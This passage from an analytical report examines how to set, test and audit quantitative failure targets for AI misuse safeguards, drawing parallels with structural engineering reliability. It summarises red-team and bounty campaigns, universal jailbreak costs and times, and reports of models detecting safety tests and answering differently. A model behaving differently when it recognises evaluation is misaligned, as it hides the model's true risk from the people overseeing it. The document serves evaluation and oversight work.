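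Critics of the practice point out that the baseline can rise with each release. If each release may add 10 percent to the risk of the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without any of them breaking the rule. Comparisons between companies have a similar flaw. If five equally capable models are available, and any one of them would be enough to raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 2 percent, withdrawing one leaves the chance at 2 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together have doubled the chance of an attack.

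A developer could measure uplift against a world without AI models, as Clymer and colleagues do, and report separately how much of that uplift other models already provide. A regulator could then see both the total risk and the part that the developer can still prevent. The argument for measuring marginal risk is that a refusal protects nobody if the user can get the same answer elsewhere. This is a good argument about a single answer at a given time, but it does not require a moving baseline for the total risk.

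The EU Code also limits the drift. It allows a lighter assessment for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, but only if there are no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A chain of comparisons then has to start from a model that someone has assessed in absolute terms. Small increases in risk could still add up along the chain unless developers compare each new model with the first.

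### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies setting these limits at all. They argue that early analyses of nuclear risk established levels of risk that society accepted and that engineers still apply to safety-critical and military systems. In their view, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced those methods and terms with looser ones, and cite an arms race and speculative existential dangers to justify accepting more risk. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where they want developers to meet the established limits. They hold that decisions about acceptable loss of life should be made through democratic deliberation.

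The history of xAI's criterion supports part of this argument. Within a year, xAI chose the number and the test, reported results when it wished, and then withdrew the number, all without needing anyone else's consent.

Critics can reply that the established limits do not transfer easily, because misuse depends on people's decisions rather than equipment faults. A public body that adopted a nuclear limit would have no accepted way to test a chatbot against it. Public deliberation is also slow, and models change every few months. If companies had to wait for it, there would be no limits in the meantime.

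This reply is a stronger argument against borrowing a number from another field than against letting a public body set one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 goals rest on a choice about how much added risk is acceptable, and a public body can make that choice without knowing how to build a reactor. Building codes are a weaker precedent for democratic control because committees of engineers chose most of the targets in them.

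Koessler and colleagues are more willing to let companies set risk thresholds first, but they also regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define them. The two papers therefore differ mainly over what should happen until regulators act. One workable arrangement would be for a public body to set the accepted yearly harm and for developers to propose the corresponding answer rates for their own models. A national regulator would still be deciding partly for people abroad, who can be harmed by a jailbroken model but have no say in its limit.

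## Testing whether a safeguard meets its target

A developer can test a claim about how often novices get past its safeguards by paying people to act as novices and counting how many succeed. The count gives a useful upper limit on the failure rate if failures are fairly common or trials are cheap. For the strictest targets, failures are rare and trials are expensive, so part of the claim has to rest on extrapolation, which is much harder to justify for AI than for buildings.

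### The number of trials

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n when n is large. With one failure in n trials, it rises to about 4.7/n.

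| Target | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A good safeguard can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 percent, one-fifth of what a 1-in-20 target allows, it has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. The developer could instead run 181 trials and allow up to four failures, which supports the same 5 percent limit. The safeguard would then pass 96 percent of the time, but the test would need about three times as many trials.

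The developer has to choose these numbers before the test starts and report every test it runs. A safeguard with a failure rate of exactly 5 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing one 59-trial test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. If testers break the safeguard and the developer fixes it, the trial count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

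### What counts as one trial

When a target is set per attacker, one trial is one person's whole attempt. The tester should resemble the design attacker, have the same access and budget, and keep going until they get the answers or run out of time. If an attempt takes 80 hours, checking a 5 percent target with 59 testers takes 4,720 hours, which costs about $470,000 at $100 an hour. Checking a target of 1 in 2,000 would take 480,000 hours and cost $48 million, which is hardly practical with human testers.

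AI attackers are far cheaper than human testers, but 6,000 runs of one model are not 6,000 independent attackers, because every run will miss any kind of attack the model can't generate.

Queries from one person have the same weakness. Suppose 20 testers send 10,000 queries each and none of them gets a harmful answer. Counting these as 200,000 trials would put the failure rate per query below 1 in 67,000. But a tester who hasn't thought of the right approach may send 10,000 variations on wrong ones. To estimate how many attackers would succeed, we should count each tester as one trial, and 20 trials without a failure only put the upper limit at 14 percent of attackers.

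Even a target per query needs a correction for this. If k testers send m queries each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two queries from the same tester, the queries are worth about

k·m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With a ρ of only 0.01, the 200,000 queries are worth about 2,000. More queries from the same people barely help, because the total can never exceed k/ρ, which is also 2,000.

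### Red-team results for Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports four red-team campaigns, each against a different classifier design, in enough detail to calculate these limits. The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak.

To grade the answers, the researchers put each question to a model without safeguards, and a language model turned the resulting answers into a rubric listing the details a harmful answer would contain. A tester's answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the undefended model's. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The bounty grew with the number of questions answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The researchers left out accounts with a refusal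 rate of 5 percent or less, since their owners were probably using the free access for something else.

The last two columns below are calculated from the counts, treating queries as independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
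| Cheaper two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The second system's rate is about half the first's, but the difference could easily be luck. The second campaign had 24.5 percent of the queries, so if both systems had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5 percent chance of turning up in it. The chance of two or fewer turning up there would then be about 25 percent. The same calculation comparing the old design with the final system gives 15 percent.

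Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers the probability of a gap that large arising by chance to 4.5 percent. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. The evidence is weaker than the 4.5 percent figure suggests, because the queries were not independent and one skilled tester can account for several vulnerabilities.

The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the comparison. For the last two systems, the researchers gave testers practice questions with their rubrics, paid more for attacks that worked on most questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. Better-informed testers should find more working attacks, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

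The evidence on universal jailbreaks is more persuasive. Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and testers said they had spent an average of 27 hours finding them. One attack on the single-exchange classifier got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Testers found no attack that did this against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. With no universal jailbreak found in 1,736 hours, the upper limit on the rate is one per 580 hours, so a person with the testers' skill who works for 80 hours could have up to a 13 percent chance of finding one. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take about 4,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Both figures assume that every hour is equally productive. If 80 people each give up after an hour, they add 80 hours to the total, but their attempts don't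 show what one person could do in 80 hours.

Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty limits how long people keep trying. A tester who wants $100 an hour and sees a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000 should stop after 35 hours, whereas someone planning an attack may carry on for months.

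### Very low failure rates in software

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time between failures would be about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

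They also asked whether engineers could predict the failure rate from the progress of debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring it down to the required rate, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini showed that an engineer who starts with no firm opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for T hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another T hours. By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that someone would find a universal jailbreak of the final classifier system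 in the next 1,736 hours of similar effort. About 220 people could put in those hours in one eight-hour day.

These results do not rule out measuring reliability against less extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore adds that where they can, following a standard alone may miss chances to reduce risk. Systems that receive few inputs also need less testing. By Butler and Finelli's formula, 16 days of testing could show the same one-in-a-billion reliability for a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each.

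Misuse safeguards are partly like that program. The invented harm budget, with only 20 attackers a year, required a failure rate of just 1 in 2,000 per attacker. Testing is difficult because a realistic trial takes weeks, instead of the program's tenth of a second.

### Extrapolating from physics

Engineers can't test a beam's target of 1.3 failures in a million by counting failures either, because that would take 2.3 million beams. Instead, they measure how loads and strengths vary, and use mechanics to work out when a load will exceed a beam's strength.

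Testing fifty specimens of the beam in the first section would give the standard deviation of the resistance to within roughly 10 percent. If the standard deviation were 44 kilonewton-metres instead of 40, β would fall from 4.7 to 4.4 and the failure probability would rise fourfold, to about 5 in a million. Fifty ordinary measurements can therefore determine a one-in-a-million probability to within a factor of four or five, if the assumed curves are right. Observing fifty beams survive a year would show only that the failure rate is below 6 percent.

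The assumed curves are a weakness, but the mechanics is well established and will not change. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast engineered systems, which follow fixed physical laws, with AI models, whose workings are opaque and change with each release or round of training. They conclude that standard calculations of the mean time between failures are insufficient for AI. A developer could fit a curve to its classifier's scores and extrapolate to the cut-off, but no physical law determines the shape of the curve's tail, and attackers try to write requests whose scores fall there.

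### Forecasting rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-developed statistical substitute for physics. A model's answer can vary when a query is repeated, so a query it has refused every time so far may still have, say, a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use it to measure how close each failed attack came to succeeding, much as an engineer can measure how close a beam came to its limit.

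Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and then extend the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent moves a third of the way to zero when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that trend continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. In a release that receives 100,000 such queries, the worst one would therefore succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 for the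 worst query in the test.

The researchers tested the method on automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, that share fell to 72 percent, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low 72 percent of the time.

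Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of tries.

The method extends a test by a factor of up to 1,000, which is more than adding human testers could plausibly achieve. However, it assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. It also forecasts the success of queries, while a harm budget concerns people. It seems well suited to estimating how often ordinary traffic will produce a harmful answer by chance, but not to predicting when somebody will invent a new jailbreak.

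Researchers can also try to produce the rare outputs on purpose to study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for sampling realistic transcripts that contain a given rare behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has enough examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, finding each example takes about a million samples, so the baseline needs the most sampling for the rarest failures.

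### Success over repeated attempts

A developer can also measure how an attacker's success rate grows with repeated attempts, then extrapolate to more attempts than it tested. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, which found that the share of harmful requests that eventually succeed grows predictably with the number of attempts.

Testers need the whole curve because the success rate on a first try can be very misleading. Suppose 1 percent of first tries succeed. If every harmful question has a 1 percent chance on each try, 63 percent of the questions will get an answer within 100 tries. If instead 2 percent of the questions get an answer half the time and the rest never do, only 2 percent will get one within 100 tries. A benchmark with one try per question cannot distinguish these two safeguards.

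Extending the curve is safest when the attempts are mechanical variations on one another, because the hundredth attempt is then much like the first. But a person who learns from each refusal may make no progress for 50 hours and then find a method that works on everything.

### Time to first break

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they have found one in every system tested. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for one model, and more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later.

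One jailbreak time per model is little data, but a gap this wide is still informative. If jailbreaks arrive at random at a constant rate and the two models were equally hard to break, the chance that the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first is 1/(1 + 42), or 2.3 percent. The second model was therefore probably harder to break. It is uncertain how much harder, because a single observation of seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from 2 to 280 hours.

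Estimating a novice's chance of success from expert times requires knowing how much longer a novice would take. If an expert needs seven hours on average to break a safeguard, one who works for 80 hours is almost certain to succeed. For a novice to have at most a 5 percent chance in 80 hours, novices would have to need at least 1,560 hours on average, or about 220 times as long as experts. UK AISI expects that a novice would take "far longer" but gives no ratio. To use expert times for a novice target, a developer would have to estimate the ratio by having both groups attack the same safeguards, perhaps older and weaker ones that novices sometimes break.

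Jailbreak times also vary greatly between developers and topics. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that the team needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours for others, but only about 10 minutes on less protected topics. Cybersecurity seems harder to protect than biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so that version counts as having had no trials.

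Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it received, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar methods.

When a target specifies an attacker, money is a more useful unit than hours because the description includes the attacker's budget. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models in July 2026. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, a clear failure against almost any design attacker. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. These two results are encouraging,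 but the novice described by Clymer and colleagues can spend up to $30,000, so a test that ends at $14,000 covers less than half of that budget.

### How results go out of date

A test result applies to one version of the safeguards and to the attacks known at the time. New attacks can appear quickly. In June 2026, Schneier on Security covered one such case in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of how long a human expert takes to find a jailbreak is much less useful once such a tool exists.

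Developers also change the system themselves. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and its successor Astra refused 91.5 percent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The miss rate fell by a factor of about five from one model to the next, and a later change could raise it again. Small changes matter too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks even if the classifier is perfect, and recommends testing the whole system end to end.

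OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks against each new model, which software engineers call regression testing, and adds new rounds of automated attacks. Regression tests take little effort and detect old weaknesses that have returned. They cannot show on their own that a safeguard meets its target, because the developer has already fixed the system against every attack in the set.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. UK AISI saw a few cases of models noticing an evaluation and acting differently. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a model recognises a share q of the tests and always refuses in those, the measured miss rate is (1 − q) times the true rate. If q is 0.9, the true rate is ten times the measured rate, and more trials would not reveal the error.

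Separate classifiers are less exposed to this problem because they only score text and have no other behaviour to switch to. Tests would also be harder for the model to recognise if they were run on the live service through ordinary accounts, with requests written the way real users write them.

### How often to retest

The time between tests depends on how quickly the safeguards weaken and how much margin the last test left. Let p* be the target and p₀ the upper limit from the last test. If the failure rate doubles every h months as attackers learn, the limit reaches the target after h·log₂(p*/p₀) months. A developer that needs r months to respond must therefore retest after

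T = h·log₂(p*/p₀) − r

months at the latest. The table assumes a target of 5 percent, a doubling time of two months and a response time of one month, the stand-in that Clymer and colleagues use.

| Testers, all unsuccessful | Upper limit | Months until the next test | Testers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | Already overdue | – |
| 99 | 3% | 0.5 | 209 |
| 149 | 2% | 1.6 | 91 |
| 299 | 1% | 3.6 | 82 |
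| 598 | 0.5% | 5.6 | 106 |

A test result that only just supports the target is out of date as soon as the test ends. In this example, the cheapest plan is to test to about five times the target's strictness and repeat the test every three to four months. At 80 hours per tester and $100 an hour, this costs about $660,000 a month. The doubling time is the weakest input. A developer must estimate it from its own record of bounty reports and repeated tests, and should assume a short doubling time until it has that record.

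Gradual weakening is only part of the problem, because a universal jailbreak can defeat the safeguards overnight. Suppose ν new ones appear each year, nobody reports them, and each stays open until the next test finds it and the developer spends a time r on the repair. On average a jailbreak appears halfway between two tests, so the share of time during which the safeguards are open is about

ν·(T/2 + r).

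Chemical plants use the same formula for hidden faults, such as the silent sensor failures in the section on false refusals.

If four new jailbreaks appear each year, each takes a day to repair, and the safeguard may be vulnerable at most 5 percent of the time, the developer must test every seven days. If each test finds an existing jailbreak only half the time, the average wait for detection rises from half the testing interval to one and a half times the interval, so the developer must test every 2.4 days. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, or 4.4 hours a year, no testing schedule is frequent enough, because a single repair takes longer than that. The developer would have to block the affected topic or suspend access as soon as it learned of a jailbreak, and find most jailbreaks before attackers did.

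No company can run a 299-person test every week, so a developer needs two schedules. It would measure the failure rate with large human tests every few months and before each major release, and use automated attacks and a permanent bounty to search for new jailbreaks every day. It would also help to track the highest elicitation probability seen in real traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, because it can rise before the first harmful answer reaches a user. Any change to the model, the classifiers or their cut-offs should trigger at least the automated tests, and a change large enough to make the old results irrelevant should trigger a new human test, however recent the last one was.

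## Auditing a target

A developer whose target for missed harms is too strict to test directly would need an audit of how its staff build and run the safeguards, as well as how often red teams beat them. Construction has a similar problem. Collapses are too rare for anyone to audit a building's failure probability by counting them, so building codes regulate the work instead, including who checks the calculations, tests the concrete and inspects the site.

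### Who checks the work

Annex B of BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002) recommends more independent checking where a failure would do more harm.

| Reliability class | Examples | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm buildings | The designer | The builder |
| RC2 | Homes and offices | Someone else, usually in the same organisation | The organisation, under its own procedures |
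| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | A different organisation | A third party |

These checks are meant to catch gross errors, such as leaving out a load or misreading a drawing. For the top class, the annex normally recommends better checking over raising the design loads by 10 percent. Designers may also use a smaller safety factor for a material if inspection is stricter than their class requires, because the factor then has less variation to cover. The annex is only guidance in the European text, but Denmark has made it binding in its national version, Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024).

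In Germany, a state-approved checking engineer, the Prüfingenieur, reviews the calculations for larger buildings and usually visits the site. In many states the building authority appoints this engineer and a public scale sets the fee, so a designer can't choose a lenient checker. Britain requires a "Category 3" check for its most complex highway bridges. Engineers from a separate organisation do their own analysis from the drawings, without using the designer's calculations, which helps them catch a wrong assumption that someone reading those calculations might accept.

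Britain introduced independent checks of this kind after several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) describes those collapses as the end of a period of euphoria about a new technology.

Structural codes do set numerical tests for materials. Under the European concrete standard, EN 206, a plant in continuous production crushes samples and compares their strengths with the characteristic strength f_ck, which 95 percent of the concrete should exceed. The average of at least 15 results must be no lower than f_ck + 1.48σ, where σ is the standard deviation, and no single result may be more than 4 megapascals below f_ck. If f_ck is 30 megapascals and σ is 4, the average must be at least 35.9 megapascals and every sample at least 26. An inspector can check this in an afternoon. Codes can therefore require tests of inputs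 to the failure probability, such as concrete strength, even though nobody can test the probability itself.

Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, warn that even an experienced engineer checking a large computer model struggles to find a mistake because there is so much irrelevant detail. An auditor who receives a developer's entire log archive would have the same difficulty.

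### Ronan Point

Sometimes builders follow the building code, but the code is wrong. Early on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block in east London, lit a match and set off a gas explosion. It blew out the load-bearing walls at the corner of the flat. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the corner of the building all the way to the ground, killing four people.

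The official inquiry, led by the barrister Hugh Griffiths, found that the explosion had not been unusually strong and that the design complied with the building regulations. The regulations simply did not ask what would happen if a wall disappeared. The inquiry estimated that gas explosions strong enough to damage a structure happened about 3.5 times a year per million homes. For a block of 110 flats that stands for 60 years, this gives a chance of

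110 × 60 × 3.5/1,000,000 = 2.3 percent,

so about one such block in 43 would have a damaging explosion in its lifetime.

In 1970 the government changed the regulations to require designers of buildings with five or more storeys to show that the loss of any one structural member would bring down no more than 70 square metres or 15 percent of a floor, whichever was less, and that the collapse would not spread beyond the adjacent storeys. A member that failed this check had to withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals, compared with the roughly 20 at which the Ronan Point wall had given way.

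A stricter β for the old load cases would have done little to prevent the collapse, because the explosion was not among them. Engineers could also apply the new rule without an accurate explosion rate, because they assumed a wall was missing and limited the resulting damage. The AI equivalent would be to assume that one layer of safeguards has failed completely and limit what an attacker can then get.

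The inquiry did not blame workmanship. Investigators improved the code but missed a serious defect in the building, which workers found only when they dismantled the block in 1986. The joints were badly filled, and some were stuffed with newspaper.

Investigations also don't help if nobody applies their lessons. After a car park under construction at Eindhoven Airport partly collapsed in 2017, the Dutch Safety Board found that the direct cause was a failure to understand the consequences of the floor design. It also found a culture of blame and a reluctance to learn from incidents. Ren and colleagues point out that in 1981 a researcher had already named the same kind of mistake as the primary cause of structural failures.

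### Gross errors and the formal target

JCSS controls reliability in two parts. Engineers first assume that quality management will prevent gross errors, and the formal failure probability then holds only on that assumption. The size of what this leaves out is easy to see with a simple formula. Let e be the share of buildings with a serious undetected error, q the yearly probability that such a building fails, and P_f the formal failure probability. The overall yearly probability is

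P = e·q + (1 − e)·P_f.

Suppose one building in 1,000 has such an error and 1 percent of those buildings fail each year. Errors then cause 10 failures per million buildings each year, which, added to a P_f of 1.3 per million, makes a total of 11.3. Designing every building for a P_f ten times lower would reduce the total only to about 10.1. An independent checker who caught 80 percent of the errors would reduce it to about 3.3, without any extra steel.

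Errors cause 88 percent of the failures in this invented example, which is close to what surveys of real failures have found. Many of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, reports that inadequacies in the design and construction process cause 80 to 85 percent. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures*, an older study of 23 major accidents, found that human error was the main cause.

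The percentages are uncertain because they depend on how far investigators trace the causes of a collapse. Ren and colleagues complain that many investigators stop once they find a design or construction error, without asking why a competent person made it. The cause might have been a tight deadline, poor communication or no budget for checking. A different rule for assigning causes would change the share due to human error. In all the surveys, however, unlucky combinations of heavy load and weak material, which β measures, cause a minority of collapses.

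Larger safety factors do little about design and construction errors, for which the practical remedy is quality assurance. Ellingwood's 1987 paper *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* explains why errors are hard to treat in a design code. A factor of 1.5 on the snow load covers an unusually snowy winter, but it doesn't help if the designer forgot the snow or the builder left out half the steel.

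### Observed collapse rates

Proske compared the median calculated failure probability for several kinds of structure with their median observed collapse rate. The figures below are per million structures per year.

| Structure | Calculated | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.7 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.1 |
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.7 |
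| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

(He also lists stadiums, with a printed ratio of 2.5, but the two rates beside it give 8.5.)

Most structures seem to collapse somewhat less often than calculated. Ren and colleagues, however, report from their reading of the literature that structures tend to be less reliable than calculated, and that many scholars attribute the gap to human error. The disagreement may come partly from whether the observed rate is compared with a calculated rate or with a target. For buildings, the observed rate is a third of the calculated rate but 2.5 times the European target of 1.3 in a million. That target also applies to a single structural member, while Proske counts whole buildings and leaves out collapses in individual earthquakes.

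Dutch figures look better still. *Structural Safety in the Netherlands* (Horikx, 2020) puts the observed yearly probability of failure in recent decades below 1 in a million, while the codes require roughly 1 in 100,000. Horikx warns against treating the lower number as proof that the calculation works, because the calculation leaves out gross human errors.

The observed rates are uncertain too. *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities* (2021) is based on 321 collapses, of which 92 percent happened during construction. It estimates that the world has about 125,000 tunnels but divides by 50,000, which makes the collapse rate 2.5 times as high as the full estimate would. But contractors and owners rarely report failures, which makes the observed rate too low. The calculated probabilities also differed widely.

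Proske (2019) found good agreement between calculated and observed collapse rates for bridges. Even this agreement only weakly supports the calculations, because the models omit two things that have opposite effects. Real structures have reserves of strength, such as cladding that carries some of the load, which make collapse less likely, and they contain errors, which make it more likely. If these effects happen to cancel, the rates match even though the model explains few of the collapses.

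The formal number is therefore most useful for keeping designs consistent. A committee that computes the reliability index β for a timber roof and a steel roof under the same assumptions can see which one needs a larger safety factor, but it can't use β to predict how many roofs will fall. A target for missed harms would likewise help keep safeguards consistent, but a developer should not present it as a forecast of attacks.

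AI developers also have less reason than structural engineers to hope that hidden safety margins will make up for errors. A badly filled joint in a building matters only if a large load happens to reach it, but attackers search for weaknesses in safeguards and tell others where they are.

### The records an auditor would need

A gross error in a safeguard might be a classifier left unconnected to a new version of the app, or a cut-off reset to its default by an update. Red teams can miss such errors if they test only the main service. An auditor can often find them by comparing the number of exchanges the model answered with the number the classifier scored. If the model answered 10 million exchanges in a day but the classifier scored only 9.99 million, 1 exchange in 1,000 went unscreened. That is twice the 1-in-2,000 miss rate from the earlier harm budget, even if the classifier is perfect.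 The auditor could then examine the unscreened exchanges to see whether attackers have found the gap.

Anterola and colleagues list much of the evidence an audit of access controls would need: how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users evade monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks, and how often someone takes over an approved account. They also include the security of the model's weights and the risk that an approved customer buys access for someone else. An audit of both error targets would also need samples of refusals and a history of the system's settings.

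| Record | What the auditor works out from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team and bounty logs, including failed attempts | Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | The developer leaves out a campaign that went badly |
| Trial applications with forged or borrowed credentials | Share of impostors that the identity check accepts | Real forgeries may be better than the test ones |
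| Reports of stolen or rented accounts, with dates | Share of approved access in the wrong hands | Undetected thefts leave no report |
| Random samples of refused and answered requests | False refusals by profession, and missed harms | The developer's own staff decide what counts as harmful |
| Settings history and outage logs | Share of traffic that skipped a layer, and for how long | The logs may omit partners' platforms |

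An auditor can use account records to calculate the share of time that verified accounts are in thieves' hands. Suppose a developer has 10,000 verified accounts, thieves take over 50 of them in a year, and staff need ten days on average to notice. Stolen accounts are then active for 500 of 3.65 million account-days, or 1 in 7,300. Halving either the number of thefts or the time to detection would halve this rate, so the auditor should ask for both figures.

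Random sampling works well for checking refusals but poorly for finding missed harms, because dangerous requests are so rare that a random sample of answered requests may contain none. The auditor should draw extra samples from just below the classifier's cut-off, where misses are more likely, and weight the results by how much traffic each score range contains. Two experts should grade every exchange without seeing each other's verdict. If they often disagree, the definition of harm needs to be refined before anyone can use the measured failure rate.

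Developers could match the level of checking to the potential damage, as EN 1990 does, with outside auditors for the most dangerous models and a separate internal team for weaker ones. Their published policies fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. EN 1990 recommends a second check for an ordinary office block, but an outsider could not confirm from most of these policies that anyone rechecks the safety team's work.

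### A floor for every developer

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyberattack ability that would apply to all developers. If a model sometimes completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network, its developer would have to strengthen the safeguards. An independent tester can check this today if everyone agrees beforehand on the test software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Anterola and colleagues set the budget at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

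The floor applies when the lower confidence limit on the completion rate is above zero. With the exact statistical interval specified, a single success is enough to meet that condition, even though the wording was meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time would therefore reach the floor in 40 percent of ten-attempt tests and 64 percent of twenty-attempt tests. Requiring a lower limit above 1 percent would fix the problem, since a model would then need at least two successes in ten attempts.

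The other half of the proposal is exposure, or how much the safeguards and access rules reduce the harm. Outsiders can't measure this without the company's records. Anterola and colleagues call the floor "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no public body can demand those records from every developer and penalise one that misses a shared limit. They suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's SB 53 could eventually provide those powers.

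Two releases in April 2026 illustrate what a shared floor would change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed its cyber ability as "High" under its own policy, which led to extra safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An auditor comparing each company with its own policy could have found both compliant. This case concerns only written triggers. A company can protect a model without one, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so unless it has promised to.

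### Audits in law and in the White House accord

American rules are moving towards outside audits faster than towards a shared number.

| Measure | Independent audit | What a developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not required | Its own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not required | Its own published framework, plus incident reports within 72 hours |
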